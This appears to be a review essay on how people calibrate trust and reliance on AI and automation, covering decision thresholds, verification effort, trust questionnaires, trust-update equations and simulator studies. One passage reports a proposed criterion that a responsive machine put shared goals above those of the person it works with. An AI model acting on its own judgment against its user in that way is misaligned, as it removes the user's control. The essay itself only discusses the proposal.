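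Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, allow for both. In their model, a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and deciding alone takes effort worth λ points. If the program is right with probability c and the user with probability a, accepting earns c − (1 − c)β on average, while deciding alone earns a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when:

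c ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose λ is 0.3. If a mistake loses 1 point, the threshold is 0.75 − 0.3/2 = 0.60, so the user may as well accept the labels on blurred pictures too. If a mistake loses 9 points, the threshold is 0.72 and the user should reject them. The user's mental model is the same in both cases, so accepting a label on a blurred picture doesn't show that the mental model was wrong.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose the program labels each picture in an album "private" or "fine to share". The user loses 10 points for sharing a private picture and 1 point for holding back a harmless one. If the "fine to share" labels are right 95% of the time, a user who accepts one loses 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average. If the "private" labels are right only 80% of the time, a user who accepts one loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. If checking a picture takes effort worth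 0.3 points and always reveals any error, the user should check the "fine to share" labels and accept the "private" ones, even though the "fine to share" labels are more often right.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Users can also partly check a label. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI and chooses how deeply to check the result. The first checks catch obvious errors with little effort, while deeper ones may mean redoing the work or asking an expert. The paper gives s + s²/2 as one example of the effort required, where s runs from 0 (no check) to 1 (a full check).

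In the photograph program, suppose that a check of depth s catches a share s of the errors and that each error caught saves 10 points. The program is wrong on 10% of clear pictures, so checking one saves 0.1 × 10 × s = s points on average, which is always less than the cost. Checking a blurred picture saves 4s points on average. A full check (s = 1) of a blurred picture saves 4 points and costs 1.5, so the user should check blurred pictures fully and not check clear ones.

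This assumes that the user can see at a glance which pictures are blurred. Telling clear pictures from blurred ones perfectly gains only 3 percentage points over accepting every label. If checking for blur takes five seconds per picture, the user spends 500 seconds on 100 pictures to avoid three errors, or nearly three minutes per error. A user who could correct a wrong label later in one minute would be right to skip the check, though a researcher who scored each decision by its outcome would record over-reliance on the labels for blurred pictures.

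People do respond to these incentives, as they did in the maze experiments when more money was at stake. In the last of those experiments, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), people also put a higher cash value on explanations that were easier to follow or that dealt with harder mazes. These results show that people adjust in the right direction, but not that they weigh effort against benefit accurately.

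*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a spectrum of how easily people can check an AI's output. Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but if an AI's errors are random, no explanation will help a user find them. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), links to sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. The same paper cites an experiment in which a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people took diagnostic advice. This isn't surprising, because such a warning doesn't identify which answers to check.

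Designers can instead make people think about the task before they see the AI's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people in one such experiment also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. The method seems to have made them rely on the AI less without making them much better at choosing when to rely on it.

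### Why trust and reliance come apart

The decision rule depends on the user's own accuracy, which users can only estimate, so a user who badly overrates themselves can decide poorly even with a perfect mental model of the program. Suppose someone knows exactly how accurate the photograph program is on each kind of picture, and effort doesn't affect their choice. If they believe their own accuracy is between 60% and 90%, they will reject only the labels on blurred pictures and score 87%. If they believe it is above 90%, they will reject every label and score 75%.

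In a 1994 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, people running a simulated process plant tended to take manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automatic controller was low, and to leave the controller on when the reverse was true. Lee and See report that errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were surer of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. They also describe a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. Alarcon and Capiola discuss users' skills, but their diagram doesn't separately include users' beliefs about those skills.

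Workload can also make reliance differ from trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people monitoring a highly reliable system alongside other tasks were poor at detecting its failures. In an earlier study, people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all failures. Later experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults replicated the 1993 result. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) similarly reports a driving-simulator experiment in which more reliable automation increased drivers' trust but reduced their situation awareness.

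Moray pointed out in 2003 that when operators monitor a system poorly, which researchers often call complacency, they may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Even an operator who checks the system as often as this balance justifies will miss some failures. So to show that an operator is complacent, an experimenter has to work out how often they should have checked, as well as how often they did.

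Some researchers have proposed giving automation final authority in urgent cases, because an operator may have no time to switch on a controller they trust. Risk can also make people reject a system they think is fairly good. Alarcon and Capiola compare a programmer who uses AI to build a spam filter with one who uses it to process customers' payments. Both might believe the AI is right 98% of the time, but only the first is likely to find that good enough.

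People also rely on machines for reasons unrelated to how good they think the machines are. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. Alarcon and Capiola add slips, such as pressing a button by accident, which may still give the correct answer. If a user of the photograph program slips on two labels in 100, a researcher who records only the button presses will mistake the slips for changes of trust.

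### Alarms and silence

The user of a warning system must decide whether to act when an alarm sounds and whether to carry on when the system gives no sign of trouble. Joachim Meyer called the first compliance and the second reliance, though elsewhere "reliance" covers both. In an experiment Meyer published in 2001, people were more cautious with a system that signalled danger than with one that signalled that all was well.

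The two can deserve very different amounts of trust. The table shows three versions of the photograph program's blur warning for a set of pictures in which a fifth are blurred.

| Warning | Blurred pictures marked | Clear pictures marked | Warnings that are correct | Unmarked pictures that are clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 5% | 82% | 97% |
| Too frequent | 90% | 30% | 43% | 97% |
| Often absent | 50% | 5% | 71% | 88% |

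False alarms make the second version's warnings much less believable, but the absence of a warning is still almost as informative as in the first version. In the third version, misses mainly make the absence of a warning less informative. A user of the second version could sensibly ignore its warnings and still take an unmarked picture to be clear. A single trust rating could not describe this user's attitude to the system.

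### Feeling and mental effort

Alarcon and Capiola place attitudes to a machine on a chart of valence (how pleasant the attitude is) against cognitive effort.

| State | Valence | Cognitive effort | Support for its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Positive | Moderate | Proposed |
| Distrust | Negative | Moderate | Proposed |
| Suspicion | Negative | High | Largely follows from the definition, with some experimental evidence |
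| Curiosity | Positive | High | Largely follows from the definition, with little evidence about machines |
| Complacency | Positive | Low | Good evidence of poor monitoring, less about feeling |
| Under-reliance | Negative | Low | Some evidence about feeling, but low effort is mostly proposed |

All of these positions are formal propositions in the article, but some have more support than others. Alarcon and Capiola define suspicion as a state of increased mental activity and uncertainty in which a person suspects bad intent, so its position on the chart largely follows from the definition. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Gay and colleagues in which alerts led people to look for more information. People became suspicious if what they found was negative, but the alerts alone did not make them suspicious. Their suspicion then made their performance worse.

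The definition of curiosity likewise includes interest and mental engagement. Alarcon and Capiola cite a study in which using ChatGPT made students more curious, but say that nobody has identified what triggers curiosity about explainable AI. They also suggest that risk turns curiosity into suspicion. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same odd label with either one cent or ten dollars at stake.

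Under-reliance fits less well, because it is a behaviour and the other states are attitudes. Studies have linked negative emotions to less use of algorithms, which supports giving it a negative valence. But a person can reject good advice after much thought, as a confident expert might. In a 2024 study by Gaube and colleagues, explanations reduced under-reliance, which harmed performance more than over-reliance did.

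The proposal that calibrated trust takes moderate effort is the hardest to assess. A user who has learnt about the blur needs almost no effort to accept a label on a clear picture, while a doctor checking a risky diagnosis should use a lot. "Moderate" might simply mean as much effort as the case deserves. That definition would be sensible, but it would make the proposal untestable, because no experiment could find a well-calibrated user who made the wrong amount of effort.

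The chart also shows trust and distrust as opposites. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, with the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 for use with automation. They treated its twelve items as measures of a single quality, although seven express trust and five express distrust. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then complete the questionnaire. Two separate factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers much better than one.

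Part of the split between trust and distrust may come from the wording, because the trust items are all positive and the distrust items all negative. But someone could also have both attitudes at once. A user may readily accept the photograph program's labels on clear pictures but be wary of its labels on blurred ones, and the chart would need at least two points to represent that user.

### Measuring calibrated trust

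Even a well-tested trust questionnaire can't show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody knows which score out of 7 corresponds to an accuracy of, say, 84%. Researchers also need a measure of what the system can do and a way to compare it with what the user thinks or does.

Some studies just ask users whether their trust is appropriate. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, mostly in their twenties. Each person chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Three of these statements measured calibration, including "I rely on the system appropriately". People who trusted their system more rated their trust as better calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and people with higher calibration ratings reported relying on the system more (0.60).

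Rehman says that these answers measure perceived calibration. The survey didn't record which system each person had chosen or how accurate it was. Someone who expects 99% accuracy from the photograph program and someone who expects 84% will probably both say that their trust matches its performance. The strong link between trust and calibration is another reason to doubt that the answers reflect actual calibration. If a system is worse than its users think, trusting it more makes calibration worse, so there is no general reason for the two to rise together. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may simply feel confident about their trust. The statement about relying appropriately may also have strengthened the link with reliance, because it mentions reliance.

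The survey is more informative about explanations. Rehman's model links how well a system seems to explain itself to reliance, through understanding, trust and perceived calibration, but the coefficient for the whole chain is only 0.05. Trust was more closely related to how accurate people thought a system was than to how well they thought they understood it.

Comparing the accuracy users expect with the system's record is a better method, but it measures only beliefs. To measure decisions, most experiments count how often people accept right and wrong outputs. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that this count can lead to contradictions. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that people lost most by accepting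 wrong answers, which counts as relying on it too much.

Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, because the choice makes no difference when they agree. They then divide the person's losses into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other, discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases.

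Suppose the photograph program chooses between two labels, and its errors are independent of the user's. In 100 pictures, the program and the user disagree on about 33, of which 24 are clear and 9 are blurred. The ideal user follows the program on the 24 clear pictures, a reliance level of 73% of the disagreements.

| User | Reliance level | Score | Points lost through the wrong level | Points lost through poor discrimination |
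|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 73% | 87% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the program | 100% | 84% | 3 | 0 |
| Follows it in 73% of disagreements, at random | 73% | 81.5% | 0 | 5.5 |

The last user, who follows the program at random, does so exactly as often as they should, but would do better to always follow it. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would call this reliance appropriate. To rely on the program better, the user who always follows it needs to know that it sometimes does worse than they do, while the random user needs to know in which cases it does worse.

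Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had missed. Researchers who use the method must record what people would have decided alone and state what each outcome is worth. If those values leave out effort, a user who sensibly skips a laborious check will still seem to have lost points.

### Is calibration the right aim?

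Alarcon and Capiola cite Erin Chiou and John Lee in support of their information-processing claim, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) explains that Chiou and Lee object to making calibration the goal. They think research on calibration neglects cooperation and the ability to recover from trouble, and they want designers to support a continuing process of trusting in which the machine responds to the person.

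Chiou developed the objection with another co-author, Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, which contrasts an "information processing view" with a "relational view". On the first view, the operator is a processor with limited capacity, and the designer's job is to present the right information at the right time. Chiou and Lee accept that people need information and have to process it. But they argue that this view suits a person supervising a machine with a well-defined task, and that in complex work people must often make hard decisions however much information the machine provides. They would therefore study the person and the machine as a pair. Their article supports Alarcon and Capiola's claim only insofar as it accepts that information is necessary.

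A responsive photograph program might notice that its user keeps overruling it on blurred pictures, and ask for a sharper picture instead of offering a label. This gives the user a better option, which no display of confidence could do. Chiou and Lee propose five criteria for responsivity:

- The machine has the resources for its task and makes clear when it doesn't.
- It anticipates the person's needs and notices when they have missed a signal.
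- It makes clear who is doing what.
- It keeps track of its surroundings.
- It puts shared goals first, even over those of the person it is working with.

They were still developing these criteria into a measure and had not yet tested it with participants.

Benk and Sokol (2026) make a related objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI which path to take. It recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the AI's measurement of distance was justified, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits problems in which the options, goals and possible outcomes are known, and that researchers have applied it to other problems without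 checking whether it fits. They see the same limit in Guo's method, which needs a known payoff for every outcome. They add that an AI may change what its user wants, and so change the standard for judging the AI.

The best reply is that people still need calibrated trust when they work with a responsive machine. If the photograph program prompts its user for a sharper picture, the user has to judge whether it does so in the right cases. If a machine puts shared goals above the user's own, the user needs to know when it will do so and how well it understands those goals. People might also trust an attentive, pleasant machine too much when its advice is bad. Similarly, it was still useful for the hiker to know that the AI was reliable about distance, as long as the hiker didn't treat information about distance as advice about safety.

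There is also some evidence that people treat machines differently from human partners. In a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), people running a simulated plant could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to a supposed human operator, which was actually the same controller. Participants' beliefs about how trustworthy they seemed to others affected whether they delegated to the supposed person, but not to the machine. The controller couldn't hold a conversation or adapt to its user, so the result may not apply to current AI agents.

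Experimenters could measure how much responsiveness adds by giving two groups the same information about a program's errors and letting the program adapt to only one group. If that group made better decisions, the improvement could not be due to the initial information. Its members would still have to notice and interpret the program's responses, so a supporter of the information-processing account could also cite the result as support. The two sides would disagree more clearly about whether to build a better display next or a program that behaves differently.

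## How experience with a system revises trust and the mental model

A person's decision to rely on a machine affects what they can learn about it. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. People use a machine they trust, and seeing how it behaves changes their trust. If they distrust it, they leave it switched off and have little chance of finding out that it is better than they thought.

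Some systems are harder to evaluate than others when operators don't rely on them. An operator who ignores an automatic cue to a possible target can still see whether the cue was right, but one who controls a pump by hand can't see what the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest that this may be why trust in such a controller didn't fully recover when its reliability improved.

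Suppose the photograph program has a setting that files pictures automatically. Two users are each right on 75% of pictures and turn the setting on only if they expect the program to do better. One expects it to be right on 76% of pictures and the other expects 74%. It is actually right on 84%. If each initial expectation counts for as much as 25 observed labels, the first user will expect 80% after seeing 25 labels, 21 of them correct. The second never turns the setting on, so still expects 74%. Lee and See similarly argue that a small difference in initial trust can lead one person to fully automatic control and another to fully manual control.

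Luck also affects who gives up. There is a 29% chance that at least one of the first two labels is wrong, in which case the first user's expectation drops below 75% and they give up too.

Experience should correct people who expect too much of a machine more easily than people who expect too little, because the first group will see it fail. But this works only if they check its output. Lee and See note that people may monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. For example, if a program labels 84% of items correctly, a user who checks a quarter of the labels and assumes the rest are right will think the program is right 96% of the time.

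### An equation for trust after a fault

Faults reduce trust gradually, and trust also takes time to recover after a repair. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can account for this. They describe it only in words, but its simplest form is:

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

T is the person's trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine carried on as it is, and τ is the time constant, which sets how fast trust changes. If T* stays fixed, the solution is:

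T(t) = T* + (T₀ − T*) × e^(−t/τ)

Here T₀ is trust at the start. Trust covers about 63% of the distance to its new level in one time constant.

Suppose an operator's trust is 80 out of 100 when a fault begins, the faulty machine warrants a trust level of only 40, and trust adjusts with a time constant of 5 trials. An engineer repairs the machine after 10 trials.

| Trials since the fault began | Level trust is moving towards | Trust |
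|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80.0 |
| 1 | 40 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 40 | 54.7 |
| 10 (repair) | 80 | 45.4 |
| 11 | 80 | 51.7 |
| 15 | 80 | 67.3 |
| 20 | 80 | 75.3 |

Trust falls by 7.3 points on the first trial but by only 1.2 on the tenth. Ten trials after the repair, the operator still trusts the machine slightly less than before the fault.

Lee and See report that the time-series equation from Lee and Moray's 1994 experiment accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. This is a good fit, but most equations that carry over the previous value would also fit fairly well, because what an operator did a moment ago is a good predictor of what they will do next.

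An average can also hide how individuals change. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that many people may not change their reports about an AI at all after feedback, so the average change depends on both how likely people are to revise a belief and how much they revise it when they do. An average drop of 2 points after an error could mean that ten people each lowered their estimate by 2, or that one lowered it by 20 and nine didn't change theirs. The equation describes the first case well, but in the second case, the nine people who didn't react may need a clearer display.

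### Faults that people can predict

Lee and See distinguish a passing fault, such as a worn part that someone replaces, from a lasting one, such as a software bug. With a lasting fault, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. In the equation, T* can then rise even though the machine performs no better.

In the research they review, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large but constant error, which an operator can learn to correct for. People also relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance. A fault in one controller didn't reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

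Some studies found that trust dropped steeply once reliability fell below a certain point, but their estimates of that point ranged from 60% to 90%. A threshold that varies so widely between systems is of little use to designers.

### Falling and recovering trust in automated cars

Two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019 tested whether warning people of a fault in advance protects their trust. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at intervals while an automated car drove them along a motorway. In the first experiment, the car malfunctioned for about half of the 31 participants, pulling over and stopping. Their trust averaged 5.69 before the malfunction, 5.06 just after it and 5.74 after more trouble-free driving. A request to take the wheel caused a smaller dip, which also disappeared. When a second request came near the end of the drive, trust fell again and had not recovered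 by the final rating.

In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction during practice. When a malfunction occurred during the main drive, their trust hardly changed (5.75 to 5.67), while it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among participants without this preparation. The information did not noticeably lower initial trust.

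This result is encouraging for transparency, but each group had only 11 or 12 people. The researchers tested for a drop within each group rather than comparing the two drops. It is also impossible to tell whether the explanation or the practice produced the result.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied risk as well as failure. Forty people made three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes, and could watch YouTube videos while the car drove itself. The first drive was in sunshine. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. For this drive, the researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

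| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers' behaviour changed along with their trust, as the loop implies. However, when the car drifted towards the lane marking, it put drivers in danger and also gave them evidence about how well it drove. Some may have concluded that the automation was bad at driving in rain, which would be a change in their mental model and not only a response to risk. All the drivers also did the low-risk drive first, though greater familiarity would probably have increased trust.

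In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Among people who had these failures early, trust dropped at once, then recovered fully but more slowly. Ebinger and colleagues suggest that a failure contradicts a driver's mental model immediately, but the driver needs time to build the failure into a new one. They didn't measure mental models, and the slow recovery may have a simpler explanation. One swerve is strong evidence that the car can swerve, while a minute of steady driving is only weak evidence that it won't do so again, so a sensible driver would regain trust slowly.

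On either explanation, the equation needs one time constant for losing trust and a longer one for regaining it. Unlike their trust, drivers' attention shifted about as quickly in both directions, toward the road after the failure and then back to the video.

### Trust built from separate memories

The equation reduces a person's experience to one level of trust. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) instead simulates a user who remembers individual events. Each memory contains the cues in the situation, the user's choice and the outcome. The simulation runs on ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human memory and decision-making, and has no special mechanism for trust.

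A memory's influence depends first on its activation:

Aᵢ = log(Σ tⱼ^(−d)) + noise

Each tⱼ is the time since the user had or recalled that experience, and d is a rate of decay, which Lebiere and colleagues set to 0.5. Recent and repeated experiences therefore count for more. The simulation then lowers the score of memories that don't resemble the present case:

Mᵢ = Aᵢ + Σ P × similarity

The sum runs over the cues. The mismatch penalty, P, is set to 1, and similarity ranges from 0 for an exact match to −1 for a complete mismatch. The simulation turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the remembered outcomes, which gives an expected result for each option. The simulated user picks the option with the best expected result, observes what happens and stores a new memory.

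The table applies this to the photograph program, without the noise and with each weight set to e^M. The user has three memories of accepting a label.

| Memory | Outcome | Weight if the new picture is clear | Weight if it is blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred picture, 1 trial ago | Wrong | 0.368 | 1.000 |
| Clear picture, 4 trials ago | Right | 0.500 | 0.184 |
| Clear picture, 16 trials ago | Right | 0.250 | 0.092 |

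For a clear picture, the memories of correct labels have 0.750 of a total weight of 1.118, so the user gives the label a 67% chance of being right. For a blurred picture, the same memories lead the user to give it only a 22% chance. The user has never worked out a rule about blur, but behaves much like someone who has. A single level of trust could not produce both expectations, so the memory model comes closer to what a mental model has to do.

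Lebiere and colleagues compared the simulation with 16 people who had searched aerial images for a red circle. On each trial, the searcher could ask an automated assistant or a human commander for an arrow pointing towards the target. The assistant answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. A display showed the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

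With both cues, the simulated users chose the assistant on 82% of trials, and when they turned to the commander, the assistant would have failed 81% of the time. With only one cue, the assistant would have failed on about 48% of the trials where they turned to the commander, so they often waited unnecessarily.

The simulated users estimated the assistant's reliability at 77 to 81%, close to the real participants' average ratings of 74 to 82%. Lebiere and colleagues call this well calibrated, but the assistant was right only 70% of the time. Users probably overestimated it because they had more experience of the trials on which they chose it. They mostly chose it when its cues looked good, and on those trials it was right 77 to 82% of the time, so they seem to have judged it accurately for the occasions when they used it.

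### Whether early errors weigh more

Lee and See conclude that first experiences have a lasting effect. In a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis, people who started with an unreliable system trusted and relied on it less even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined.

The equation alone doesn't predict this, because with a time constant of 5 trials, an error from 50 trials ago has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of one from the last trial. In the memory model, it still has 14% of the weight. The loop can also prolong the effect, because someone who stops using a machine after an early error forms no better memories to replace the bad one.

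Lebiere and colleagues used their simulation to predict the effect of an attacker secretly making the assistant fail more often. Random extra failures lowered its reliability from 70% to about 63%, and the simulated users turned to the commander on an additional 8 to 12% of all trials. When the same number of failures came in the first third of the trials, they turned to the commander on a further 7 to 9%. Failures in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones, so the increase came from the failures being early rather than concentrated. According to the paper's text, estimates of the assistant's reliability also fell after early failures, but its table of ratings shows no such fall, so the prediction about choices is better supported than the one about beliefs.

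Making the assistant unusually reliable at the start also caused harm. When the display showed only the age of the data, simulated users became less cautious, choosing the commander on 16% of trials instead of 28%, and most of this drop was in cases where the assistant tended to fail. Lebiere and colleagues did not test any of these predictions on people.

Ebinger's study found no effect of a failure's timing on drivers' trust. An early failure reduced trust by 30.9% on average and a late one by 34.6%. But with 20 people in each group, the true difference could be as much as 12 points in one direction or 19 in the other. The "early" failure also came after two complete drives, although the researchers told participants that each drive used a different version of the system. Most importantly, the researchers compared immediate drops in trust, while Fox and Boehm-Davis's result concerns how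 long the effect of a bad start lasts, so both findings could be right.

### Learning by watching and by correcting

People can avoid the loop by watching a machine they don't use. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) showed groups of people half an hour of video of self-driving cars behaving either well or badly. A week later, 75 of the original 83 participants returned to watch a power plant or a robotic assembly line working properly. Before and after each video, participants answered 18 questions about the system in it.

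Trust fell after the bad driving and rose after the good driving. Jin and colleagues had expected people who saw the bad driving to trust the second session's machine less, but those people tended to end up trusting it more, perhaps because they compared it with the cars. The difference was clear among people who watched the assembly line, but there was no reliable difference among those who watched the power plant. Participants could also see one another's reactions and comments, which may have strengthened the effects.

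Video gives a distrustful person evidence they would otherwise never collect, but someone else chooses the clips. An editor could make a convincing half-hour video of the photograph program's mistakes or of its successes, and a viewer of either one would not learn that the program is right 84% of the time.

People can misjudge a system's accuracy even when they see every output. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review a program's answers over three rounds and estimate its accuracy after each. The program was right on 80% of items in every round, but the researchers told some participants that it was learning from their feedback.

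In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a program had found the human faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Both groups thought the program became less accurate over time, and those who redrew boxes perceived a greater decline. In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and people thought it became more accurate.

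Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing a box makes an obvious error more memorable, while choosing the words that best explain a passage's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion, brings people closer to the program's way of working. But perceived accuracy also rose among people who sorted passages without giving feedback, so feedback can't fully explain the increase. According to the paper's abstract, correcting objective errors lowered trust. The group had found this in an earlier study, but trust did not differ significantly between types of feedback in any of these three experiments.

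These results are hard to explain with any model in which expectations simply move towards observed performance, because people's estimates moved in opposite directions on different tasks even though accuracy was the same throughout.

### Prompts that respond to behaviour

If people don't revise their trust on their own, a system could prompt them when their behaviour suggests a mistake. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, define over-trust as the user thinking the machine is better at the task when the user is actually better. The system infers what the user thinks from their choice of automatic or manual control. Their program gave a prompt when a user chose automatic control despite being better at the task and had also done so on at least one of the previous two choices.

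The experiment used a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% after a storm began. Participants who examined the images themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time. An indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

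Without prompts, people inspected 15% of checkpoints by hand before the storm and 22% during it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the written prompt "This choice might not be a good idea", the rate rose from 17% to 63%. A red warning sign, a falling tone and a drone with cartoon eyes produced rates of 37 to 42% during the storm, but these were not reliably higher than the rate without prompts.

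Accuracy during the storm was 72% with the written prompt and 60% without a prompt. The differences among the five groups were not significant, but a real improvement is still likely. Someone who inspects 63% of checkpoints by hand at 86% accuracy and leaves the rest to a drone that is right half the time should score about 73%, compared with about 58% for someone who inspects 22%. The experiment left out 78 of its 194 participants because they hadn't inspected enough checkpoints in time, so the prompts might work differently for people who struggle with the task.

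Okamura and Yamada interpret the change as recalibrated trust, but they measured only choices. People may have followed the prompts without changing their view of the drone. An experimenter could test this by stopping the prompts, letting the weather clear and then starting another storm. People who had learnt what storms do to the drone would switch to manual inspection without a prompt.

The method also requires the system to identify when its user would do better alone. If it can, a designer could have it hand over the task instead of prompting the user, at least when the user has time to take it on.

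### When the system changes

Experience with a system can mislead users after a developer updates it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how an update can make a user's mental model outdated, so that the joint performance of user and system drops, then returns to its earlier level as the user adjusts. It calls the difficulty of understanding what an update has changed "update opacity".

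This can happen even when an update makes a program more accurate. Suppose that out of every 100 pictures given to the photograph program, 20 are blurred, 20 are clear pictures of animals and 60 are other clear pictures. A new version raises the program's accuracy on blurred pictures from 60% to 95%, but lowers it on clear pictures of animals from 90% to 60%. Its accuracy on the other clear pictures stays at 90%.

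| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 84% | 85% |
| User who rejects only the labels on blurred pictures | 87% | 81% |
| User who rejects only the labels on clear pictures of animals | 81% | 88% |

The program has improved by 1 point, but a user who keeps the old mental model scores 6 points lower than before. The user will eventually notice the errors on animals, because they accept those labels. If they no longer look at the labels on blurred pictures, they may never find out that those labels are now excellent.

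How fast the user adjusts depends on how they weigh old experience. Say they have seen 200 labels on clear pictures of animals, 90% of them right, and give every label equal weight. They will need to see more than 200 new ones before they expect the program to do worse than their own accuracy of 75%. If their expectation instead follows the first-order equation with a time constant of 5 such pictures, they will need only four. But someone who forgets this quickly will also overreact to a few chance errors when nothing has changed.

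A notice about the update could help the user decide how much of their experience to discount. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Pareek and colleagues in which even a simple notice that a model had changed helped repair trust after failures. It also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a model after an update made it worse. People may assume that the latest version is the best, so a bare notice could restore unwarranted trust. A notice that the program now handles blur well but has trouble with animals would let the user go straight from 81% to 88%.
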